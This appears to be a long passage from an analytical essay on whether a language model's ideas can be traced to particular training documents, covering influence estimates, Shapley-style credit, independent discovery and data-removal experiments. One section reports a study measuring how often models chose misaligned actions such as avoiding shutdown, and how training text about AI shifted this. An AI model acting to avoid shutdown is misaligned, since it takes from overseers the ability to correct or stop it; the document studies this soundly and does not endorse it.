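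Models can also learn correct ideas that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with meaningless names. One document might state that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. No document stated that City 50337 was Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km from it. The model could still identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could report how biased the coin was, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

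The models did worse when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt. This suggests that the models formed the idea during training rather than working it out from remembered examples when asked. The ability was unreliable, however, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

A defender of the supporting-document view could let several documents support an idea together. Exact distances to three suitably placed cities are enough to fix a location, so three documents could jointly entail that City 50337 is Paris, given some knowledge of geography. But Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 training examples for each place, which contain a huge number of such trios, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. The coin is a harder case because no number of flips entails that it lands heads 70% of the time; they only make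 this more probable. A strict entailment test would therefore exclude every flip, even though the flips were the model's only evidence of the bias.

In later experiments, models learned ideas even further from the training text. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then behaved more generally as if it were living in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. These experiments fine-tuned models on narrow sets of examples, so they don't show how often models form unstated ideas during ordinary training.

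A document may also affect how much a model learns from another document. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises research indicating that models learn more from sources whose claims agree with other training data than from those whose claims conflict with it. A document that never mentions an idea could therefore make a model more likely to adopt that idea from a document that states it.

Mathematical reasoning is a more ordinary example. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions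 with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never for the mathematical questions, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

The influential documents for mathematics often demonstrated a method, in formulas or code. A document that influenced one question about the slope of a line usually had a similar influence on other slope questions. Ruis and colleagues used the ordinary loss, so their scores may have the fault that Yu and colleagues identified. But that fault alone does not easily explain the contrast, since Ruis and colleagues did find answers to many factual questions with the same method.

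The lower figure for the larger model is weak evidence against the finding by Chang and colleagues that influence and support align more closely as scale increases. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data.

A page that explains how to calculate slopes entails the answer to a particular slope question when combined with the numbers in that question, but it does not state the answer. If entailing the answer in this way counts as support, every page that explains the method is a source of every such answer. Otherwise, a correct answer may have no source, even though the model learned the method from its training data.

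Some useful training data does not even explain a method. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn more from ordinary language, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, structured data. This data contributes to what the models can later express, but it would not turn up in a search for documents that state or entail an idea.

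## The view that the question has no unique answer

Each definition of a source so far has something in its favour. This suggests a more sceptical view, that the question has no single correct answer:

1. Asking where an idea came from leaves four things open: what to remove from the training data, what to compare the result with, how to average credit, and what counts as the same idea.
2. Reasonable ways of settling these four things give different answers.
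3. Nothing in the model or its training data selects one way of settling them.
4. The question therefore has no unique answer.

### Choices that change the answer

Li, Zhao and colleagues defend part of this argument in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). They hold that a training example's influence depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to explain, what the researcher does to the example, and how training would have gone after that change. In controlled experiments, exact calculations under different specifications of these three factors ranked the examples differently, so better estimates would not remove the disagreement.

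Developers who omit a document can either train on the other 999 or replace it with an unrelated one to keep the amount of training the same, a choice that is easy to overlook. The choice matters more when one item of data affects which items come later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems whose behaviour changes the data they later learn from. Omitting one item there can alter everything that follows, so a researcher has to decide whether to hold the later data fixed.

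For version A, where the model needs at least 50 of the 1,000 documents, and version B, where each document adds less than the one before, the definitions give these answers:

| Way of answering | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one document | No source (each effect is 0) | Each effect is 0.00000046 |
| Remove all 1,000 together | The whole group (effect of 1) | The whole group (effect of 0.99995) |
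| Smallest set that is enough | Any 50 | Any 231* |
| Smallest set whose removal ends the idea | Any 951 | Any 770* |
| Necessary part of some sufficient set (NESS) | All 1,000 | All 1,000* |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/951 each | 1/770 each* |
| Shapley value | 0.001 each | 0.001 each |
| Banzhaf value | About 10⁻²¹⁷ each | 0.000068 each |
| Documents that state the idea | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |

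\* Counting the model as expressing the idea if it does so with a probability of at least 0.9.

Some of these answers are compatible because they measure different things. For example, a document can have both a responsibility of 1/951 and a Shapley value of 1/1,000. But someone who asks how many documents the idea in version A came from could be told none, 50, 951 or 1,000.

The rules for averaging credit can disagree even more widely than the table shows. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives the general formula for a semivalue, which can be written as

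credit of i = Σₛ wₛ · (average effect of adding i to a set of s other documents)

The weights wₛ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In version A, the average effect is 1 when s is 49 and 0 for every other size, so each document's credit is w₄₉. The Shapley value sets all 1,000 weights to 1/1,000. The leave-one-out rule puts all the weight on s = 999, which makes w₄₉ zero. Other choices of weights can give each document any credit between 0 and 1.

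The Shapley value gives a unique division of credit only once someone has defined what each set of contributors is worth. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, compare three ways to pay news publishers when an AI search tool uses facts they reported, and prove that all three are Shapley values. The first divides the payment for each fact equally among all the publishers that carried it, and defines a set of publishers' worth as the share of the facts that its members carried. The second pays only the publisher that carried each fact first, so a set is worth the share of the facts that its members carried first. The third pays publishers according to how often they would complete the answer if they joined in random order, and a set is worth 1 if its members cover every fact in the answer and 0 otherwise. These payments are for articles that the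 tool retrieves, not for training data, but a scheme for training data would need a similar definition of worth.

Unlike the documents in version A, real data points differ from one another, and their ranks can depend on how a researcher scores the model. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* tests several defensible scoring choices, such as how to score models trained on very few examples. Some points kept nearly the same rank, but a typical point could move considerably. If a developer discarded the lowest-ranked 10%, the choice of score would change the outcome for 2% to 5% of the points.

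The Banzhaf value may be less sensitive to such choices. It gave the most stable rankings on practically every dataset in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), although in the earlier tests it was about as unstable as the Shapley value for two of the three types of choice. But stability is a weak reason to call a rule correct, because a rule that gave every document the same credit would be perfectly stable.

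### How broadly to state the idea

A single sentence can express several ideas, some broader than others. Suppose a model writes that routinely feeding antibiotics to livestock breeds resistant bacteria. An investigator could look for the source of that specific claim, of the broader claim that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistance, or of the general principle that populations exposed to a poison tend to evolve resistance to it.

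Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 documents in version A make the claim about livestock. Another 4,000 documents describe insects that became resistant to insecticides, and these bear only on the general principle. If the model needs 50 documents to express an idea at any of these levels, a document about livestock receives the following scores:

| Statement of the idea | Documents that state or imply it | Leave-one-out effect | Responsibility | Shapley value |
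|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routinely feeding antibiotics to livestock breeds resistant bacteria | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria | 1,000 | 0 | 1/951 | 0.001 |
| A poison that kills most of a population leaves resistant survivors to breed | 5,000 | 0 | 1/4,951 | 0.0002 |

The document, the model and the sentence are the same in every row, but the document passes the removal test for the narrow claim and fails it for the two broader ones. These results are correct, since the document is indispensable only to the narrow claim, and a defender of the test might call this an advantage. But they give no reason to pick one row when someone asks for the sentence's source.

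Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023), in *Diffusing the Creator*, notice a similar problem with generated images. Whether a user could have made an image without the generator may depend on whether we mean the exact pixels or just something "in the ballpark".

Identical words can also express different ideas. Mobius and colleagues give the example of two news outlets that each publish the sentence "This decision was a mistake" about different decisions. Their system uses a language model to break articles into single facts and comments, compares each comment together with the event it concerns, and then merges equivalent items from different publishers.

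Errors in merging can greatly affect individual publishers. If the system fails to recognise two wordings of a fact as the same, one publisher can appear to be its only carrier, and the completion rule may then pay that publisher a large share. In total, however, the errors partly cancel. Mobius and colleagues deliberately introduced errors at rates of up to 20%, including wrong merges and wrong splits. For established news organisations, the advantage of the first-publisher rule over equal division stayed between 7.6 and 8.1 percentage points. This suggests that random mistakes at one level of detail have little effect on the overall result. Unlike those mistakes, moving from the claim about livestock to the claim about antibiotics in general enlarges the set of documents every time.

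### The first text and the texts in the training data

Someone who asks where an idea came from may want to know who had it first. The text in which that person stated the idea can differ from the texts that spread it, and both can differ from the texts in the training data.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) describes how scientists working independently often make the same discovery, sometimes years apart. He calls such discoveries "multiples" and argues that they suggest a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem. This hypothesis is itself a multiple, since Francis Bacon set down some of its main parts at least 350 years before Merton wrote, and Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among those who stated it later. In 1922, the sociologists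 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases, and the hypothesis became well established in sociology.

If a language model expresses this hypothesis, an investigator might trace it to Bacon as the first author, or to Ogburn and Thomas, who helped make it familiar. But the model may have trained on none of their work and learned the hypothesis from recent textbooks. Whether Bacon counts as first also depends on how broadly the investigator states the idea, since he supplied only parts of it. Sociologists of science use the term "adumbrationism" for the error of reading a later idea into an earlier text that does not contain it.

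Two imaginary histories of the documents in version A show why descent matters. In the first, one author wrote an original text and the other 999 authors repeated it, directly or through one another. In the second, all 1,000 authors had the idea independently. The texts and the model could be identical in both histories. Leaving the original author's text out of the training data changes nothing in either case. But if that text had never been written, the other 999 documents might not contain the idea in the first history, while in the second they still would. The effect of removing a text from the training data can therefore be 0 when the effect of removing it from history is 1.

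A scientific idea might reappear even if its first discovery were erased from history. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". It mentions Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The later scientists' texts were not derived from his.

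*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tested Merton's ideas on more than 40 million journal articles. The researchers counted papers as the same discovery if they independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. They concluded that breakthroughs tend to be multiples, although the number of papers per discovery followed a long-tailed distribution instead of the Poisson distribution in Merton's model. The evidence is indirect because papers can play the same role in later citations without making the same claim.

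Citations could help an investigator distinguish copying from independent discovery, but they tend to disappear as an idea becomes common. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." People come to treat an idea as standard knowledge and stop citing its author, until only a few remember who that was. Modern cosmologists, for instance, rarely cite Einstein's papers on relativity. The documents that express the most redundant ideas in training data are therefore likely to contain the least information about where those ideas came from.

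Dates are not a reliable substitute. In the news data, one specialised website ranked 95th among publishers under equal division and fourth under the first-publisher rule. Mobius and colleagues do not believe that it reported the facts first, and attribute the jump to recorded publication times that happened to sort early. They also point out that even correct times show only who published first, so they cannot identify who found out first or distinguish copying from independent reporting.

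### A definite answer to each precise question

A critic can reply that the question is still meaningful, just as distances are real even though "How far is it to Paris?" has no answer until someone gives a starting point. Every number in the tables above is exact once the rule, the unit and the statement of the idea are fixed. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) treats credit this way, describing data values as relative to both a measure of what sets of data are worth and a choice of weights. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* recommends choosing the quantity to estimate before looking for a method to estimate it.

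This reply refutes the view that attribution is hopeless, but it does not show that there is a unique source in every case. A precise question can have many equally good answers. In version A, for example, any 50 documents are as good an answer as any other 50. It is also harder to make a question precise for ideas than for strings, because someone has to decide which of the model's answers express the idea, and some cases will be borderline.

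### Letting the purpose decide

The reason for asking can often determine which question to ask. In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined argue that AI systems can usefully give different forms of attribution for different purposes, such as providing evidence for a claim, showing respect for other people's work, and directing readers and money to its authors.

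People who ask which document an idea came from may need different facts without disagreeing about anything. In version A, a reader who wants to check the claim needs only a few good documents that state it. A developer who wants the model to stop expressing the idea must remove at least 951 documents, while one who wants to preserve it in a smaller training set must keep at least 50. A historian wants the document that stated it first, even if the model never trained on that document.

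When money is involved, declining to choose a rule still affects who gets it. If AI companies pay authors nothing because nobody can measure contributions exactly, they are treating every document's credit as zero and keeping all the value. Removing a whole group of documents can have a large effect even when removing any one has a tiny effect, so tiny leave-one-out effects don't justify paying nothing. Paying every contributor equally assumes instead that each of n contributors deserves 1/n. If the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's final training mix shared the credit for one idea equally, the 1,000 documents that state it would together receive about 0.00003%, and a cake recipe would receive as much as a medical textbook.

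Either simplification might be defensible for a particular aim. An equal dividend could be a reasonable way to share the gains from AI with the public, but it would do little to reward people for writing medical textbooks. Partial evidence can also support a better division than either. If a model reproduces a phrase that appears on only one obscure website, that is a reason to give the site more than zero and more than an equal share. But a document's causal effect does not by itself establish a moral claim to payment, so this evidence does not settle how much the site's author deserves.

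However, a purpose can be too vague to select a single rule. The three rules for news publishers are all meant to pay for information. Mobius and colleagues compared them on 1,974 search queries about the conflict between Iran and the United States in June 2026. One broadcaster received 0.62% of the total under equal division and 4.70% under the first-publisher rule. The first-publisher rule rewarded early reporting but paid nothing to 34.6% of the publishers that had carried at least one of the facts or comments used. This might discourage those publishers from taking part. Mobius and colleagues describe the choice between rewarding early reporting and rewarding availability as normative. Khosrowi and colleagues similarly accept that disputes over who created an image often depend on value judgements that their criteria cannot settle.

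### Ideas with only one carrier

The rules largely agree when an idea occurs in only one document and that document is enough for the model to learn it. Without the document, the model does not learn the idea, so the document's leave-one-out effect and responsibility are both 1. It is the only supporting document, and by itself it forms the only minimal sufficient set. Adding it to any set of other documents raises v from 0 to 1, so every semivalue gives it a credit of 1. Someone asking about descent may still get a different answer, because the document may repeat an older text that is missing from the training data.

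The rules also converge in the news data. When Mobius and colleagues considered only the articles retrieved for each query, 86.2% of the facts and comments in the answers had a single publisher, and the share of payments that went to established news organisations differed by no more than about a percentage point between the rules. But much of this apparent uniqueness came from looking at too few articles. In the index of all the articles collected for the study, only 27.2% of the items had a single publisher, and the average item had 22.4 publishers. An investigator who finds one matching document in a small sample of training data should therefore not conclude that the rules would give the same result.

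Almost any idea also becomes rare when stated narrowly enough. Adding a particular farm, drug and year to the claim about livestock could leave only one document that matches. That document would be the clear source of the detailed claim, but the model might have learned the general idea elsewhere.

### Which premises survive

The question does leave choices open, so premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is true of ideas that many documents contain but false of many ideas that only one document contains, so the argument cannot show that no idea has a unique source.

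Premise 3 is secure for version A because the documents in that version are interchangeable. In real training data, documents differ in clarity, length and date. These differences may favour some documents once someone has chosen a rule, but they do not determine whether the rule should be based on clarity, irreplaceability or being first.

The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, because even if nothing in the model or its data determines an answer, something else might. A person's purpose can determine one, at least when it is specific enough. The history of the training run might also determine one if the model learned the idea from some documents before it saw the others, and if the records of the run are not forged.

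## How much a language model's ideas depend on single documents and on groups

The views differ most on ideas that a model would still have if any single document were removed from its training data. If such ideas were rare, the removal test would usually identify a source, and the other definitions would rarely be needed. Researchers have tested whether they are rare by training models with and without particular documents or groups of documents. Most of these models are small because each comparison takes many training runs.

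### Single documents

Some of the most direct measurements of a single document's influence come from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly 2 million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300. A document's influence on a test text is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy at predicting the next token of that text.

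For a typical news article outside the training data, each training document had an influence close to zero. A few articles were strongly influenced by one or more documents, mostly near-copies. When a test article was identical to a training document except for its web address, training on that document raised the model's accuracy on the article by 38 percentage points. The gain was 12 points for an almost identical report about former Pope Benedict, and 7 points for a report of the same ice hockey game in slightly different words. When the influence was below 2 points, the researchers saw no connection between the two texts.

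These figures measure how well a model predicts particular words, so they might barely reflect a document from which the model learned an idea in completely different words.

The method dates from 2020, when Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang studied image classifiers. They found that classifiers memorise unusual training pictures, and that one such picture can noticeably improve accuracy on a similar test picture. The later work on text found that duplication weakens a model's dependence on single documents. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the more near-duplicates an article had, the less the model's performance on it tended to depend on having that article in the training data (a correlation of −0.39).

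The design probably exaggerates the effect of single documents, for two reasons. A quarter of a collection contains fewer substitutes for any one document than the whole does, and the models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models. But larger models tend to memorise more, so they may depend more on some rare documents.

### Small effects and noisy training runs

A measured effect close to zero may only mean that random variation between training runs hid a small one. Suppose that a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ. If researchers train R models with the document and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

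σ · √(2/R)

If the standard deviation across training runs, σ, is 100 times the document's effect, researchers need 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it just to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* compared the predicted and measured effects of leaving one example out of a small network's training data. The correlation between them was close to 0 with single runs. It approached 0.9 when both were averaged over hundreds of runs, which made the effects detectable but no larger.

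In a simple curve-fitting task, the same researchers found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Because v is an average over runs, it would largely fail to capture such an effect.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced the noise by pairing runs of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia and chose 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models with one passage missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters and went through the passages in the same order. If the scores of paired models have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

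σ · √(2(1 − ρ)/R)

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of ten.

Li and colleagues' influence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. This suggests that the averaged effects contained some real signal, since predictions should not correlate with pure noise. But a rank correlation does not measure how large the effects are, and 1,024 passages is a tiny training set. If the effect of a single example shrinks as training data grows, as Dai and Gifford found for images, it would be much smaller in a commercial model.

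The evidence therefore suggests that single documents usually have effects close to zero, but not necessarily zero. This fits the diminishing returns of version B slightly better than the sharp threshold of version A. However, a small shift in token probabilities does not show that the model became less likely to express an idea.

### Why the effects of documents do not add up

Documents mask one another when each one's presence hides the effect of removing the others. Most attribution methods ignore this and add up individual effects. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods in *STRIDE* on language models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the training data for each model size. The best method's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.16 to 0.18 with the results.

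Masking may explain part of this poor performance, but other causes are possible. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports a similar score of about 0.21 on images and attributes it mainly to imperfect estimates and the randomness of training.

A high correlation would not have ruled out masking either. A random half of the training data almost never excludes all 1,000 documents on an idea, so tests on random subsets hardly ever measure the effect of removing a whole group. This is also why additive formulas could predict the average behaviour of image classifiers almost perfectly in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, even if the formulas would have failed when an entire group was removed.

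Dagli and colleagues based their method on the assumption that only a few training examples influence any given prediction. By their formula, 1,000 subsets are enough to identify about 50 influential examples among 11.4 million. An idea to which 1,000 examples contributed equally would require more than 9,000 subsets, so the method is least suited to highly redundant ideas.

Masking also makes it hard to find the group whose removal would matter most. Suppose that documents a and b both state the same important idea, and that only document c states a minor one. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, so c has the highest individual score, but removing a and b together does more damage than removing c. In 2019, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that adding up the influence estimates for individual examples often ranked groups well in simple models, although the estimated size of a group's effect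 could be far off. In 2024, Yuzheng Hu and colleagues proved that choosing the examples with the highest scores can miss the most influential group even in linear regression. Recalculating the scores after each removal partly solved the problem, but it would not help in version A, where every score stays at zero until the researchers have removed 950 documents.

High-scoring groups can still have large effects. Using a full collection of 232,585 passages, Li and colleagues removed the passages that scored highest for each of ten test passages and trained again. They measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well:

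| Passages removed | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 2.87 |
| 10% | 7.87 |
| 25% | 13.11 |

Perplexity rose about 30 times as much per removed passage for the smallest group as for the largest, mainly because the highest-scoring passages were removed first. This does not contradict masking, which would make later removals more damaging if all the passages were equally relevant. Training on fewer passages also meant fewer training steps, which probably raised perplexity too. Yet removing the lowest-scoring quarter lowered perplexity by 4.25, so part of the training data was making these predictions worse. The passages in a large group can therefore have opposing effects that partly cancel.

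### Removing everything on a subject

In an early study of this kind on a large language model, published in 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting the documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had previously had many such documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed a whole subject from the training data. They wanted models that anyone could download and modify, but that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter deleted every training document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They then trained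 models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the same number they used for an unfiltered model.

Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, but by less than some methods that suppress knowledge after training. Multiple-choice questions test what a model has learned less reliably, because models can exploit patterns in the options. Always choosing the longest answer was correct for 46% of the original questions, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

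This is strong evidence that a group of documents can be necessary for a model's knowledge of a subject. It does not show how much of the group had to be removed to have this effect, because the filter removed as much of it as possible.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied language models' predictions about how AI systems behave. The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, including the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned action, which followed the developers' intentions, and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers generated documents about AI systems in situations similar to those in one set of questions, but none for a second set. The table gives the share of questions for which each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

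| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data. Removing this text lowered the share of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set and 18 on the second, so the group had a clear effect. But the filter removed favourable as well as unfavourable descriptions of AI, so these figures are the net effect of removing both.

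The added documents made up about 1% of the training data in each case. Adding text about misaligned AI had a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second. This may reflect diminishing returns, if the web already contained plenty of similar text. Adding text about aligned AI had a much larger effect, possibly because the web contained less of it, but the two sets of documents also differed in content. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents of each kind per question and tested no other amount, so they could not determine whether 50 would have been enough.

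The effect also depended on the stage of training. After further training as an assistant, the model that had trained on extra text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. The extra text may have made the behaviour easier to correct in later training. A group of documents can therefore make a model more likely to express an idea at one stage and less likely to express it at the next.

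### Deciding which documents belong to the group

All of these experiments need a rule for deciding which documents to remove. If the rule is too narrow, the remaining documents can still supply the idea. If it is too wide, the model also loses other knowledge, and that loss may account for most of any drop in its score.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, compared a narrow and a wide rule for removing evidence of a fact from training text. They removed evidence for 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, from Persian text, then continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of it. The narrow rule deleted any sentence that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton. Across all 500 facts, this removed only 0.61% of the Persian text and left enough evidence for the model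 to learn from. The wide rule deleted every sentence that mentioned Einstein, and most of the facts the model had learned in English then did not carry over to Persian.

Sentences that mention Einstein but not Princeton can still help a model guess where he died. Deleting exact copies or labelled examples also left much of the behaviour intact in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues.

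A model may answer correctly after removal even if the filter missed nothing. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, with some of the authors left out. A considerable share of the model's answers about the missing authors still contained the right information, possibly because those authors resembled the ones in its training data. Oji and colleagues found that models appeared to have learned many more facts when the wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, a model can match a Persian name with an Iranian city without having learned anything about the person. The group effect should therefore be measured against the score that remains after removal, which may be well above zero.

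Wide rules can instead remove too much. In the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues added a second filter, which assessed the content of documents that contained the key terms. It kept nearly half of them, which suggests that many of the documents removed by the keyword rule had little to do with biological weapons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak and a strict filter for removing military knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and tracks the related subjects of history, biography and transport. A method meant to confine military knowledge to one part of the model removed more of it than either filter did, for the same loss of other knowledge. This suggests that filtering whole documents is too coarse, because a biography of a general, for example, may contain military knowledge along with much else.

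Removing every example of a situation from the training data can leave part of a model's ability to handle it intact. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on written records of chess games in which no check occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models' highest-ranked legal reply was the move played in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on replies to check. The games without checks had taught the models to choose well among legal replies, but these models were much worse than the others at avoiding illegal moves.

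### The shape of the curve

Most of these studies compare a model trained on the whole group with one trained on little or none of it. In both versions of the example, that comparison would show a large difference, so telling them apart requires testing intermediate amounts. Marosi and Antal come closest to measuring the full curve. They left all the text in place but let the model learn from only a fraction f of its predictions of selected parts, and they varied f. The selected parts were moves made in reply to a check in chess, and the names of countries' capitals in web text. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else.

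If p is the probability of a correct answer, its odds are p/(1 − p). For king safety in chess, the odds followed a straight line between those of a model that trained on none of the selected predictions and those of a model that trained on all of them:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

The formula has no adjustable parameters. In 15 small chess models, its typical error in the logarithm of the odds was 0.04, or about one percentage point when the probability is near 50%. It also worked well in somewhat larger models that kept as little as 1% of the predictions. For capitals in a model with 7 billion parameters, the typical error was 0.14, while results from two random seeds differed by 0.31. That test used only one intermediate fraction, 30%. The formula was less accurate for several other skills, with errors between 0.26 and 1.7.

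In the most advanced chess models, odds(0) was about 1.5% of odds(1). The table applies the formula to a position where the fully trained model has a 90% chance of getting out of check correctly, and compares the result with the two versions of the example.

| Share kept | Version A | Version B | Formula for chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.632 | 0.50 |
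| 5% | 1 | 0.393 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The probability falls gradually, and most steeply at the end, as in version B. If 1,000 equally useful training examples contribute to the skill, the formula implies that removing any one of them lowers the probability by about 0.00009. These leave-one-out effects add up to 0.09, while removing all the examples together lowers the probability by 0.78, about nine times as much. Masking is therefore substantial, but far weaker than in version B, where the group effect was about 2,200 times the sum. It becomes stronger as the model becomes more certain, and the ratio would be about 40 if the starting probability were 99%. These calculations extend the formula to the removal of a single example, but the smallest reduction that Marosi and Antal tested was 30%.

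A gradual decline in probability can still suddenly change what a user reads. If a model has two possible answers and always gives the more probable one, its answer in this example switches when about 10% of the training examples remain. Version B then describes the model's probabilities, and version A describes the same model's answers.

This curve may not apply to ideas, for two reasons. Marosi and Antal averaged over many chess positions or countries, and averaging can make a series of sharp thresholds look like a smooth curve. Chess moves and names of capitals also have far fewer possible wordings than most ideas. Their method removes individual predictions instead of documents, but this seems to matter less, because deleting whole games that contained a check delayed the skill 78 to 87% as much as removing the same share of predictions.

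The effect of removing a group seems fairly stable across model sizes. Removing 90% of the replies to check delayed the skill by a similar amount in chess models with between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters, measured by progress on the rest of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on ten training sets, and the choice of set generally affected models with 57 million and 760 million parameters in similar ways. The agreement was weaker on two collections of factual questions, which are closer to ideas than general text prediction is. Neither result shows how single documents affect the largest models.

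The number of documents needed for an idea also depends on what else the model has learned. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing predictions late in training, the chess models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed. The figure rises to between 3 and 7.5% if it includes a short warm-up that contained none of the restored predictions. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an artificial rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so they were not simply faster at learning anything new.

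O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still resisted relearning after further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, or about 0.06% of the models' original training data. An earlier study by Rathi and Radford, which Marosi and Antal discuss, restored filtered medical knowledge with less than 0.2% of the original training data. These results do not necessarily conflict, because 0.2% would be 1.1 billion tokens for the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. The number of documents needed to acquire an idea, such as the 50 in version A, is therefore not fixed. A model that has learned more from the rest of its training data may need fewer.

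## Whether the training run itself singles out a source

Experiments that remove documents compare finished models, so they can show how many documents a model needs to learn an idea, but not which ones a particular model learned it from. However, a model trains on documents in order. Perhaps it learned the idea from the first documents to state it, and had nothing left to learn about it by the time it reached the rest. That would be preemption, with the early documents as the cause and the later ones as unused backups. Each training run would then have definite source documents for the idea, even if nobody could identify them from the finished model.

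### The fiftieth document

Suppose the developers in version A shuffle the training data and use each document once. The model begins to express the idea after training on 50 of the 1,000 documents, so the fiftieth completes the learning. Another shuffle would almost certainly put a different document in that position. Each document has a 1 in 20 chance of being among the first 50, so two shuffles share, on average, only 2.5 of their first 50 documents.

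Paying only the author of the fiftieth document would therefore mean picking the recipient at random. On average, each author would receive their document's Shapley value, 1/1,000 of the total.

The fiftieth document is also no more the source than the 49 before it. If any one of the 50 had been missing, the model would not have expressed the idea until the fifty-first. The documents are interchangeable, so swapping the first with the fiftieth would change only which of them came last.

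A more plausible claim is that the first 50 documents are jointly the source and the other 950 are not. Halpern's modified definition can support this. As with the broken bottle, the investigator could hold fixed the fact that the model learned nothing from the last 950. Removing any of the first 50 would then remove the idea, so each of them is a cause.

Version A specifies only how many documents are enough, not whether the last 950 taught the model anything. Two different processes fit that description. Learning might stop after the fiftieth document, so that later ones leave the relevant parameters unchanged, which would be a case of preemption. Or every document might move the parameters equally far, so that the total movement is 20 times what was needed. This would be a case of overdetermination, in which all 1,000 documents have the same status. Removal experiments on finished models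 would give identical results for both processes, so distinguishing them requires a record of the training run.

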